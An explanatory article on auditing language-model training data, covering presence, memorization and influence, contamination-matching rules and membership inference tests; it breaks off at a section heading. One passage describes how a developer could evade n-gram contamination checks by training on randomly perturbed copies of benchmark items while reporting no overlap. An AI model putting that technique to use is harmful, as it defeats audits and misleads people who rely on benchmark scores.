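# Data presence, memorization and behavioral influence: three claims an AI audit can make about training data

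## The three claims and how they relate

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by training it on an enormous collection of text. Once the model is in use, other people often want to know what that text contained and how it affected the model. A publisher wants to know whether a company trained on its articles. A privacy regulator wants to know whether the model has memorized a patient's record word for word. A safety researcher wants to know whether a few thousand virology papers made the model better at something dangerous.

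Presence, the publisher's question, is whether a given item, or something close enough to count as the same item, was in the training data. Memorization, the regulator's question, is whether the model gives that particular text a higher probability than the text's predictability can explain. Influence, the researcher's question, is whether the model would behave differently if its developer had trained it without those papers. An auditor, meaning anyone who investigates such questions, can prove one of these claims without settling the other two.

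### How a model learns from text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This data, called the training corpus, is text such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, processed 4 trillion tokens in its main training stage and another 50 billion in a later one, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026).

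A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. Fifty tokens come to roughly 37 English words, by the conversion in Cooper (2026), *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Given some text, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the" it might give "stove" a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. For a passage x of ℓ tokens that follows a prompt p,

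q(x | p) = q(x₁ | p) × q(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × q(x_ℓ | p, x₁, …, x_ℓ₋₁).

The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about half of one percent. At 0.5 per token, it is about one in 10¹⁵. A very small probability can therefore still be unusually high for a passage of that length, and it is impossible to tell whether it is without something to compare it to.

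Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the text in the corpus. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, a token predicted at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and one predicted at 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model could achieve low loss on the corpus by learning how language works or by storing the text, so developers also measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. For instance, the OpenAI figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) discuss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* come from a fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code.

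Questions of presence are hard to settle because outsiders usually cannot search the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. Publishing a model's weights does not open its corpus either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have all released weights, but all three rank in the bottom half of the index, according to Stanford CRFM's web summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

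The Allen Institute released OLMo 2's training corpus along with the model, so Banaei and colleagues could search all 8.3 tebibytes of it for runs of 40 or more matching words. With most commercial models, an auditor has to work from the model's outputs or whatever the developer agrees to share.

### Presence

Let D be the training data and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the trained model. One invented example illustrates all three claims. A hiking magazine publishes an article about drinking from mountain streams, which tells readers to boil the water for five minutes. Twenty websites reprint the article with small edits, such as a new headline, a dropped paragraph or British spelling. A developer's web crawler collects twelve of the reprints but not the magazine's own page, which is behind a paywall.

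Presence is the claim that the item x is in the training data D (x ∈ D). It concerns only the data, so it is true or false before training begins. Whether the hiking article is in D depends on how closely a text must match it. D contains twelve texts that almost any reader would call the same article, but none matches the magazine's text character for character.

The data presence claim therefore needs a rule for what counts as the same item. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) count x as a member of D if D contains some y with d(x, y) ≤ ε, where d is a chosen measure of distance between texts and ε is a chosen tolerance. Setting ε to zero requires an exact copy. A larger ε also counts the reprints, which they think is sensible for language models because the model was trained on the content, even if the wording varied slightly. In *Near-Duplicate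 Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the record itself is in D from whether a non-identical member of its near-duplicate family is, because a provenance or copyright audit may have to show that a developer used one exact record. The hiking article itself is not in D, but a near-duplicate of it is.

Which of the two rules is correct depends on what the audit is meant to show. A magazine can accept a large ε if it wants to know whether a model learned from its journalism, but it needs a smaller one to prove that the crawler got past its paywall.

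### Memorization

Memorization is a claim about a trained model and a particular text. The model has memorized a text x if it gives x a clearly higher probability than it gives comparable text outside its training data. In symbols, q(x | p) > τ, where the threshold τ comes from a matched comparison that runs the same measurement on the comparable text. A model cannot have memorized text it was not trained on, so Cooper and colleagues treat the probability of such text as the level that predictability alone can produce.

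Suppose an auditor prompts the model with the opening of the hiking article and finds that it gives the next fifty tokens a probability of one in ten thousand. That sounds low. The auditor then takes articles of the same kind from the same magazine, all of them published after the developer stopped collecting data, and finds that none of their passages gets above one in 10¹⁵. The gap is eleven orders of magnitude, and good guessing does not account for it. (How to set τ so that the test errs at a known rate is a matter for the section on showing memorization.)

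The comparison also shows that verbatim output is not evidence of memorization when the model would have produced unseen text just as readily. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with the deliberately silly example of asking a chatbot to repeat a sentence, which it will do whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Short matches fail as evidence for the same reason. Any competent model of English might produce the seven words "Bring the water to a rolling boil" without having memorized them.

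Extraction is a narrower notion than memorization and means getting a memorized text out of the model by prompting it. Cooper describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Even if the model has memorized the hiking passage, it may output it with a probability of only one in ten thousand per attempt, in which case an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

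*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) lists several competing definitions of memorization, some based on planted random strings, some on extraction and some on retraining. It notes that surveys present these definitions together without working out how a result under one translates into a result under another. Two auditors can therefore both report "memorization" after measuring different things. Researchers also describe what a model stores in different ways. For Cooper, a memorized text is stored in some form in the model's weights. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deny that a model "contains" its training data in the sense that someone could retrieve any arbitrary piece of it. These statements give different impressions when read alone, but they are compatible because the first concerns the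 texts a model has memorized and the second concerns the whole corpus.

### Influence

Influence is a claim about what would have happened. Take a subset S of the training data and a behavior f that can be expressed as a number, such as the share of answers in which the model tells hikers to boil water for five minutes. The influence of S on f is

E[f(A(D))] − E[f(A(D ∖ S))],

the average behavior of models trained on all of D, minus the average behavior of models trained on D with S taken out. The same comparison works for data that someone adds or alters: only the second data set changes. The number always belongs to a pair, a set of data and a behavior. The twelve reprints might shift the advice on boiling water a good deal and do nothing whatever to the model's chess.

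The averages are needed because training is partly random. The weights start from random values and the data arrive in a shuffled order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and a difference between one model and one retrained model may be due to chance. But Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that an average describes a training procedure, while people often want to know about one specific model, the one that gave the bad advice. They instead fix the starting weights, the data order and everything else that varies, so that any remaining difference comes from the data.

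Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that data can matter without changing the average. Suppose every model trained with the reprints gives the five-minute advice in about 30 percent of answers, while half the models trained without them give it in 10 percent and the other half in 50 percent. The formula above returns zero because the average is the same. But the reprints matter a great deal to a developer who will train and release only one model, because without them that model would give the advice in either 10 or 50 percent of answers.

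Nobody can observe this quantity in a finished model. Someone has to train the other models, which is usually too expensive for a large system, or estimate the result with a tool such as influence functions, which calculate how the trained model would change if one item counted slightly less in training.

### What follows from what

Memorization implies presence, because a model cannot memorize text it was not trained on, but only at the resolution the auditor has chosen. If the model has memorized three paragraphs that all the reprints share, then some version of the article was in D, but this doesn't show that the magazine's own page was. An auditor who tests for memorization loosely but defines presence strictly can seem to find memorized text that was never in D. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing completion from extraction. A model completes a text when it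 is given the beginning and produces the rest. They call this extraction only if there is separate proof that the text was in the training data.

Presence does not imply memorization. A single page is a tiny fraction of several trillion tokens, and a model may keep no measurable trace of its wording, so failure to extract a text is poor evidence that it was absent. Presence does not imply a noticeable influence on behavior either. The qualifier "noticeable" is needed because removing any page would probably change some weight slightly.

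Influence requires at least some of S to have been in D, because otherwise D ∖ S is just D and the difference is zero. But a model can be influenced by text it hasn't memorized. Suppose that instead of one article and its reprints, the corpus held fifty unrelated articles by different writers, each recommending five minutes in its own words. The model could learn the advice from all of them together without being able to recite a sentence from any. Every test for memorization would be negative, but removing the fifty articles would still change what the model tells hikers.

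A resemblance between an output and a training document also does not establish influence. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document if many others contained the same idea. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), whose *OLMoTrace* finds word-for-word matches between a model's outputs and its training data, warn against reading the matching documents as causes of the output. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a given answer, gives a similar warning about its top-ranked results.

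What makes the claims so easy to confuse is that memorization is itself an influence, on one very narrow behavior. Let S contain only the text x, and let f be how well the model predicts x. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization in exactly this way:

mem(x) = E[performance on x, trained with x] − E[performance on x, trained without x],

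where the averages run over models trained on random subsets of the data. Put some other text or behavior in place of "performance on x" and the same subtraction measures influence in general. So an auditor who shows that a model memorized the hiking article has, in a thin sense, shown that the article changed the model. It changed how the model continues that article. Whether it changed what the model tells a thirsty hiker is still entirely open.

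The retraining definition and the matched comparison can also give different results for the same text. The matched comparison tests one model on different texts, whereas the retraining definition compares how models with different training data predict the same text. If one of the twelve reprints is removed from D, the model still predicts the article almost as well as before, so mem(x) is near zero, but the matched comparison still finds a probability far too high for unseen text. Zhang and colleagues consider this a merit, because they wanted a measure that would filter out phrases and templates that occur all over the web. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, consider it a blind spot, because a text with many near copies can be easy to extract and still score low. For a complaint about copyright or privacy, Meeus and colleagues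 seem to have the stronger argument, since the person whose words the model outputs has no reason to care which copy supplied them. The remedy is to let S be all twelve reprints.

Suppose someone removes the reprints from the corpus and retrains the model. The model can no longer continue the article, but the share of answers recommending five minutes falls only from 30 percent to 29, because hundreds of other pages give the same advice. The article was present under the generous rule and the model had memorized it, but it had almost no influence on the advice. If the reprints had been the only pages recommending five minutes, the share might have fallen to 4 percent, whether or not the model had memorized the article.

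An auditor with the whole corpus could determine whether an item is present by searching for it. The auditor would also need the model to test for memorization, and would need additional models to be trained to test for influence. If the corpus is closed, even testing for presence requires membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data.

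| Claim | Question asked | Typical evidence | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Was this item, or a close enough copy, in the training data? | A search of the corpus; training records; membership inference | Taking signs of a near copy as proof of the exact item |
| Memorization | Does the model give this text a higher probability than predictability explains? | A matched comparison with similar text the model never saw | Counting short or predictable matches, or text that the prompt supplied |
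| Influence | Would the model behave differently without this data? | Retraining without the data, or an estimate of the result | Treating a training document that resembles the output as its cause |

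## What counts as being in the training data

Whether the hiking article was in the corpus depended on how closely a text had to match it. AI developers also have to decide how close a match must be when they search their training data for benchmark questions, the test items they will later use to score the model. They try to delete these questions because a model that has trained on them gets a misleadingly high score. Developers' rules for what counts as a match differ widely.

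### Rules for matching

The simplest rule counts a text as being in the training data only if the data contains an exact copy. This rule misses a copy that differs only in having a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Most developers therefore look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, words or characters. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues define a text x as a member of a training set D if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in D. If n is the full length of x, this is the same as the exact-match rule. A smaller n allows more texts to count as members.

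OpenAI reports checking GPT-4's data for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta reports checking Llama 3's for shared runs of eight tokens. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate a computer terminal, flags an item if a single run of 13 tokens matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents an open-source model family, required a longer overlap for a match by raising its search tool's default from five tokens to eight. That tool, documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), also gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires short texts to match more closely. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a suite of models for studying memorization, requires a text of up to 40 tokens to match in full and a longer text to share a run of half its length.

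Other rules measure presence by degree. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) calculates the share of a test item's 50-character strings that occur in the corpus. An item is "clean" if the share is below 20 percent, "suspicious" if it is at least 20 but below 80 percent, and "dirty" if it is 80 percent or more. The result also depends on how the text is prepared. *MixtureVitae* (2025) converts everything to lower case and deletes common words before looking for shared runs of 13 words, so two passages that differ only in capitalization and common words count as the same.

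Edit distance works differently. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, wherever they fall, whereas an n-gram rule is very sensitive to where they fall. The two kinds of rule can disagree in both directions. Take a passage of 50 tokens from the hiking article and four texts that a crawler might have collected instead:

| Text in the corpus | Exact copy | Shared run of 13 | Shared run of 8 | Shared run of 5 | At most 10 edits |
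|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token changed in the middle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every seventh token changed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A different passage that quotes 13 tokens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paraphrase with almost no shared phrasing | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these rules finds the paraphrase, and the *K2-Horizon* developers acknowledge that their search would also miss a translation. To catch these, a developer has to compare meanings, usually by having a model turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measuring how close the lists are. This produces many more matches, many of them doubtful. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares several methods on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chatbots. In one training dataset, exact matching found 0.25 percent of the items, embedding similarity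 found 46.58 percent, and a variant that used a language model found 13.6 percent. Cooper and colleagues note that memorization researchers tend to use simple measures and small tolerances, partly because it is hard to define similarity of meaning without also counting text that a model could have produced by generalizing.

### Deleting the text and training again

If a good rule classifies a long, unusual text as absent from a corpus, a model trained on that corpus should not be able to recite it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether this holds for n-gram rules.

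Researchers trained models of several sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters (weights), on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether always choosing the most probable next token reproduced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced 151,598 sequences this way. The researchers deleted those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

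After only exact copies were deleted, the new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences word for word. The share was fairly stable across model sizes. The experiment was repeated with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a shorter run with one of the sequences. When the filter matched runs of five tokens, the share fell to about 1 percent. But so many ordinary phrases are five tokens long that this filter also deleted about 31 percent of the corpus, compared with less than 2 percent for runs of ten.

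Many of the sequences that survived exact filtering were templates, such as study-guide citations, moon-phase pages, and a family-history site that repeats the same questions for each surname. A model that has seen those questions about other families can fill in "McSweeney" from the prompt. The team searched the original corpus for texts within 20 edits of a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could complete a larger share of the survivors as the filter got stricter, which fits this explanation. The team found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage independently.

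In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-match version while retraining OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens. They removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 memorized sequences, and the new model still completed 74.4 percent of them. The higher figure is not surprising, because many of the memorized texts were software licenses and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

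These experiments show that deleting every exact copy of a text is not enough to delete the text, which matters for anyone asked to remove data from a model. They are not evidence that models often recite long texts they have had no contact with. Cooper and colleagues object that the near-duplicates left in the data were members all along. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues define membership differently but largely agree about the facts, since they call such sequences de facto members.

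### Evading every n-gram rule

These near-duplicates escaped the filter by accident, but a developer could also create them on purpose. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including a *New York Times* excerpt and a Google blog post, and made 2,000 altered copies of each. They then fine-tuned existing models on the copies. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of data.

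One method replaces tokens with random ones at least once every n positions, so that no copy contains a run of n original tokens. But different copies lose different tokens, so the model learns the whole text from enough copies. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, recited its target after training on copies in which random tokens had replaced half the text. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, because "THIS" and "this" are different tokens to a model. Cutting the text into isolated chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones on the same altered copies.

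Choosing a smaller n does not solve the problem. The developer can replace tokens more often, and nearly all English text counts as present under the rule even when n is still well above one. A dishonest developer could therefore train on disguised benchmark questions and truthfully report that no n-grams overlap.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues think that a better measure of distance would not be enough either, because any rule that compares x only with the finished data set D ignores how D was made. Nobody could have produced those 2,000 altered copies without having the original. If an audit is meant to hold a developer responsible, this is a good argument for asking which texts were used to prepare the data as well as which texts are in it.

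### When a near-duplicate looks like the original

Membership inference tests can make a different kind of error by labeling near-duplicates of training examples as members. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found this error in tests on small image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "truck". They took images that a test had correctly identified as members and searched a separate public collection for the most similar images with the same label. The model had not trained on these neighbors, but the tests often labeled them members too. For the three strongest tests, the false positive rate on the neighbors was between 3 and about 1,800 times the rate on ordinary non-members.

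Rezaei and Liu describe how this could happen in court. An auditor presents a list of images that a company allegedly used and reports a very low false positive rate for the test. The company responds with very similar images that everyone agrees it never used, and shows that the test flags those too. They compare this with forensic work on firearms, in which examiners match ammunition to a gun. The false positive rate was 0.02 percent in studies where the right gun was always among the options, and 1.5 percent in a study without that guarantee. They conclude that the tests can detect a group of similar images that the model has memorized, but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on.

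Liu, Liu and colleagues make the same point precisely for families of near-duplicates. A standard test does not distinguish the presence of the exact record from the presence of its near-duplicates. Separating the two gives four possible cases, because each can be present or absent.

| | No other family member in the data | Another family member in the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact record absent** | H₀₀ | H₀₁ |
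| **Exact record present** | H₁₀ | H₁₁ |

An auditor normally sets the test's threshold on models from H₀₀, which have seen neither the record nor anything close to it. Let A be the set of scores that count as a "yes", and let P₀₀(A) and P₀₁(A) be the probabilities of such a score in the two worlds without the record. The auditor chooses the threshold so that P₀₀(A) ≤ α, where α might be 1 percent. But the exact record is absent in H₀₁ as well, so the worst false positive rate for the claim "this record was in the data" is

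max{P₀₀(A), P₀₁(A)}.

The calibration limits only the first of these numbers, so the second can be anything up to 1. This observation is the whole proof, and it assumes nothing about the model, the test or the measure of similarity. We need experiments to find out how large P₀₁(A) is in practice.

### The CC-News experiment

Liu, Liu and colleagues took 200 passages with natural near-duplicates from CC-News, a collection of news articles, and 100 control passages with none. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They trained half the copies with the near-duplicates and half without, and randomly included or excluded each exact passage. The main test was the likelihood ratio attack, which compares a model's score on a passage with the scores of reference models that did and did not train on it.

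The test worked almost perfectly without the near-duplicates. When they were present, it labeled 99.70 percent of the absent passages as members, at a threshold meant to mislabel only 1 percent. A positive result had been about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, but with the near-duplicates it was equally likely for both, so it could not show whether the exact passage was in the training data.

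The 99.70 percent figure comes from a test with a separate threshold for each passage. A single threshold for all passages gave a false positive rate of 61 percent at a nominal rate of 1 percent, and 88 percent at a nominal 5 percent. On the control passages, the single threshold gave only 1.2 percent at the nominal 5 percent rate. The near-duplicates must have caused the errors, because a badly set threshold would have affected the controls too. The team found the same pattern with Wikipedia passages and GPT-2, a smaller model, where the false positive rate rose from 1.4 to 81 percent while the controls stayed at 1.9 percent.

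Removing near-duplicates, as developers routinely do before training, did not solve the problem. The team removed every family whose closest copy had a similarity of 0.8 or more to the passage, a common cutoff, and trained again. (Similarity is the number of five-token runs that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either.) For absent passages whose closest remaining copy had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate was 92 percent, compared with a nominal 5 percent. For those between 0.7 and 0.8, it was 99 percent.

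Paraphrases had much less effect. The team had a language model rewrite the passages to keep the facts but share almost no five-token runs with the originals. Training on these paraphrases gave a false positive rate of 10 percent, compared with the nominal 5 percent. With this amount of training, shared wording caused most of the confusion. In a separate experiment with several passes over the data, paraphrases left a clear trace, so an auditor cannot assume that they are always harmless.

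A more careful auditor could, in principle, partly distinguish the exact record from its near-duplicates. Given a random model trained on the passage and its family and another trained on the family alone, the score ranks them correctly 75 percent of the time. For the image classifiers in the same study, the figure was 52 percent, where chance is 50. But setting the threshold is difficult. If the auditor raises it until near-duplicates no longer trigger it, the test detects only 17 percent of the passages that were in the data with a family and none of those without one. The auditor could instead train reference models on the family too, but would have to find it first. For families of eight near-duplicates and a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent, the actual rate was 70 percent when the auditor had found one of the eight and 19 percent when the auditor had found two. It came close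 to 5 percent only when the auditor had found four.

All these language models were fine-tuned on a small collection of passages, which leaves a much stronger trace than a single page leaves in a model trained on trillions of tokens. The 99.70 percent is therefore not an estimate for a commercial model. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) measures presence by the number of copies in the public training data of two model families. It finds no change in the loss signal between 1 and 1,000 copies, and a signal only above 1,000. If this holds for other large models, a positive result from a loss test is more likely to come from a text repeated many times on the web than from one particular page, which makes the result even weaker evidence about where the developer got the text.

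The proof applies to large models regardless, and it gives a simple formula for the error rate an auditor would face. Let π be the share of absent records that have a family member in the training data. The false positive rate is

(1 − π) × P₀₀(A) + π × P₀₁(A).

Suppose π is 20 percent, and use the nominal rate and the CC-News result for the other two numbers. The rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.997, or about 21 percent, instead of the 1 percent the auditor would report. Even if only one absent record in a hundred had a family present, the rate would double to 2 percent. The average can also be very misleading, because disputed texts are not a random sample. For a news agency whose stories appear on hundreds of sites, π is close to 1.

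### What an auditor should declare

Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors say whether their claim concerns an exact record or its family, and that they give a verdict on the exact record only if they can rule out near-duplicates. This seems right, and a claim about the family is still worth making. In the CC-News experiment, the score correctly ranked, 98 percent of the time, a model trained on the family above one trained on neither the family nor the passage.

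The declaration should also include the passage length, the similarity measure, the tolerance and any changes made to the text before comparison. Without these, "present" could mean anything from a shared five-token phrase to a complete copy.

Claims of absence need a looser matching rule than claims about an exact record. Before an auditor uses a text as an example of something the model never saw, Cooper and colleagues require that the training data contain nothing within the chosen tolerance of that text. This is hard to verify because web crawls collect the same content from many sources, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. Banaei and colleagues searched the whole OLMo 2 corpus and removed 156 candidate texts, but they warn that overlaps of fewer than 40 words, or heavily paraphrased ones, may remain.

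A positive test on the model therefore could not show that the crawler got past the hiking magazine's paywall. The magazine would need the crawler's logs or the training data itself to show that.

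## Inferring presence from a model's outputs

The hiking magazine cannot search the developer's corpus, but it can query the model and try membership inference. Training lowers the model's loss on texts in the corpus, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that it was in the corpus. However, it is hard to know what loss the text would get from a model that had never trained on it.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed the method for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained "shadow models" on known data to imitate the target model, then trained another model to distinguish the shadow models' predictions on their training records from those on new records. The method identified membership with a median accuracy of 94 percent for classifiers trained by Google's commercial service and 74 percent for those trained by Amazon's,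 using 10,000 retail transaction records for each. Such attacks often succeed because of overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training records than on new ones. Large language models overfit less because they are usually trained on their enormous corpora about once.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test labels a text a member of the training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold τ. It makes obvious mistakes. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy, while the loss of a poem full of rare words may stay above τ even after training.

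Several scores are designed to correct for how predictable a text is. One divides the model's loss on the text by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program, because repetitive text compresses well. Another subtracts a second language model's loss on the same text. A third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions of it.

Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If M is the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

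Min-K%(x) = −(1/|M|) × Σ log q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the tokens x_t in M,

and a low score suggests membership. Take a ten-token sentence from the hiking article and set K to 20. Suppose the model gives eight of the tokens a probability of 0.9, but gives the name of a stream and its altitude only 0.01 each. The loss over the whole sentence is 1.0, while the Min-K% score is 4.6. If training on the article raised the two hard tokens to 0.1, the loss would fall by about 0.5 and the Min-K% score by 2.3.

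All these scores still need a threshold, and the right threshold differs from text to text. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which the CC-News experiment used, deals with this by measuring what to expect for each text separately. The auditor trains many reference models, about half of them with the text x and half without it, using the target model's architecture and training procedure. The auditor then records each model's loss on x and fits one normal distribution to the losses of the models trained with x and another to the rest. If ℓ(x) is the target model's loss, the score is

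Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(x)) / p_out(ℓ(x)).

Suppose the reference models trained with the hiking article have an average loss of 2.0 on it and those trained without it average 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.05, that result is about 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the training data than if it was absent. For a safety notice that appears on many hiking websites, the two averages might be 1.9 and 2.0, with the same standard deviation. A loss of 2.05 would then be about 2.7 times as likely if the notice was absent, although a fixed threshold would classify both texts the same way.

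### Measuring how often a test errs

Researchers usually summarize a test by its AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels members. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

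An auditor who wants to accuse a developer should care more about the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate than about AUC. This means setting the threshold so that, for example, only 1 percent of non-members test positive, and measuring what share of members do. The two measures can rank methods differently. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, compared scoring methods on scientific papers. Two of them had almost the same AUC, 0.760 and 0.755. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the one with the higher AUC found 7.4 percent of the members and the other found 15.6 percent.

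The reliability of a positive result also depends on what proportion of the candidates are members. With the better of those two scores, about 94 percent of positive results would be correct if half the candidates were members, but only about 14 percent would be correct if one in a hundred were.

### Why many published scores were too high

By 2024, several papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found much lower AUCs. They ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 except on code from GitHub. The best result on Wikipedia articles, with the largest model, was 0.579.

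They then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onward, while the members came from a copy of Wikipedia made before March 2020. The AUC of the same test on the same model rose to 0.796. The newer articles covered new subjects in new vocabulary and shared only 13.9 percent of their seven-word runs with the training data, compared with more than 30 percent for the original non-members. Choosing only non-members that overlapped little with the corpus also raised the AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia, from 0.516 to 0.666, even without a difference in dates.

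Maini, Jia and colleagues confirmed the problem with a control in *LLM Dataset Inference*. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on a benchmark that used older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members. They replaced the supposed members with older articles that the developers had held out of training. The model had trained on neither group, so there was no membership to detect, but the AUC was still 0.7 because the test was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

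A classifier can do that without querying the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of books published before 2020 and after 2023, which a classifier could separate by vocabulary and topic even if the model's output contained no information about its training data. The paper also examines a published comparison of Enron emails, which are in the Pile, with emails from a separate spam collection. Classifiers that read only the emails separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.98. A membership test could therefore score very well on this comparison without detecting any effect of training.

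A text-only classifier is therefore a useful control. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) included one. The classifier's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, so differences in vocabulary do not explain the higher scores that other tests achieved on the same texts.

### The strongest test, with thousands of reference models

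The near-chance results on the Pile could mean that the tests were too weak, since none of them used reference models trained with and without each text, or that a single pass through a huge corpus leaves too little trace to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had attempted. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters on documents from C4, a large collection of web text.

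For each experiment, they collected twice as many documents as one model needed and trained each model on a different random half. Each document was therefore a member for some models and a non-member for others, and members and non-members did not differ systematically in date or subject. They used 128 reference models to test each target. In the main experiment, they trained each model for one epoch, a single pass through its data, on about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from a well-known rule for training the best model with a fixed amount of computing.

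| Parameters | AUC after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The test clearly beat chance, so one pass leaves a trace, but the AUC never reached 0.7. It did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay roughly flat and suggest that small differences between training runs, or the rule for choosing the amount of data, may explain the variation. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so adding more would hardly have helped.

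Repetition made members much easier to identify. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its whole dataset. When the same architecture went through half of that dataset twice, which is the same total amount of training, the AUC was 0.744. The AUC of a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. (The 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table, probably because the two experiments used very different learning rates.) The 140-million-parameter model also reached 0.753 after a single epoch when its dataset was unusually small for its size, with about one million documents instead of seven million.

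These numbers are hard to extrapolate to commercial models. Commercial models are much larger, and Hayes and colleagues found that training data was easier to infer from larger models when the dataset stayed the same size. But developers now often train on thousands of tokens per parameter instead of 20, and Duan and colleagues found that training data became harder to infer from most of the Pythia models as they trained on more of it. These effects work in opposite directions, so 0.7 is not an upper limit for every language model. An outside auditor is still in a much worse position than these researchers, who knew the architecture and training procedure and could draw on the same pool of documents.

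The individual verdicts were also unstable, which the averages do not show. For many members, the probability that the test would identify them correctly was close to one half. That probability had an average standard deviation of 0.143, so a different random order of the training data could change a verdict from yes to no. Longer documents and those used late in training were easier to identify.

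### Members that nobody could extract

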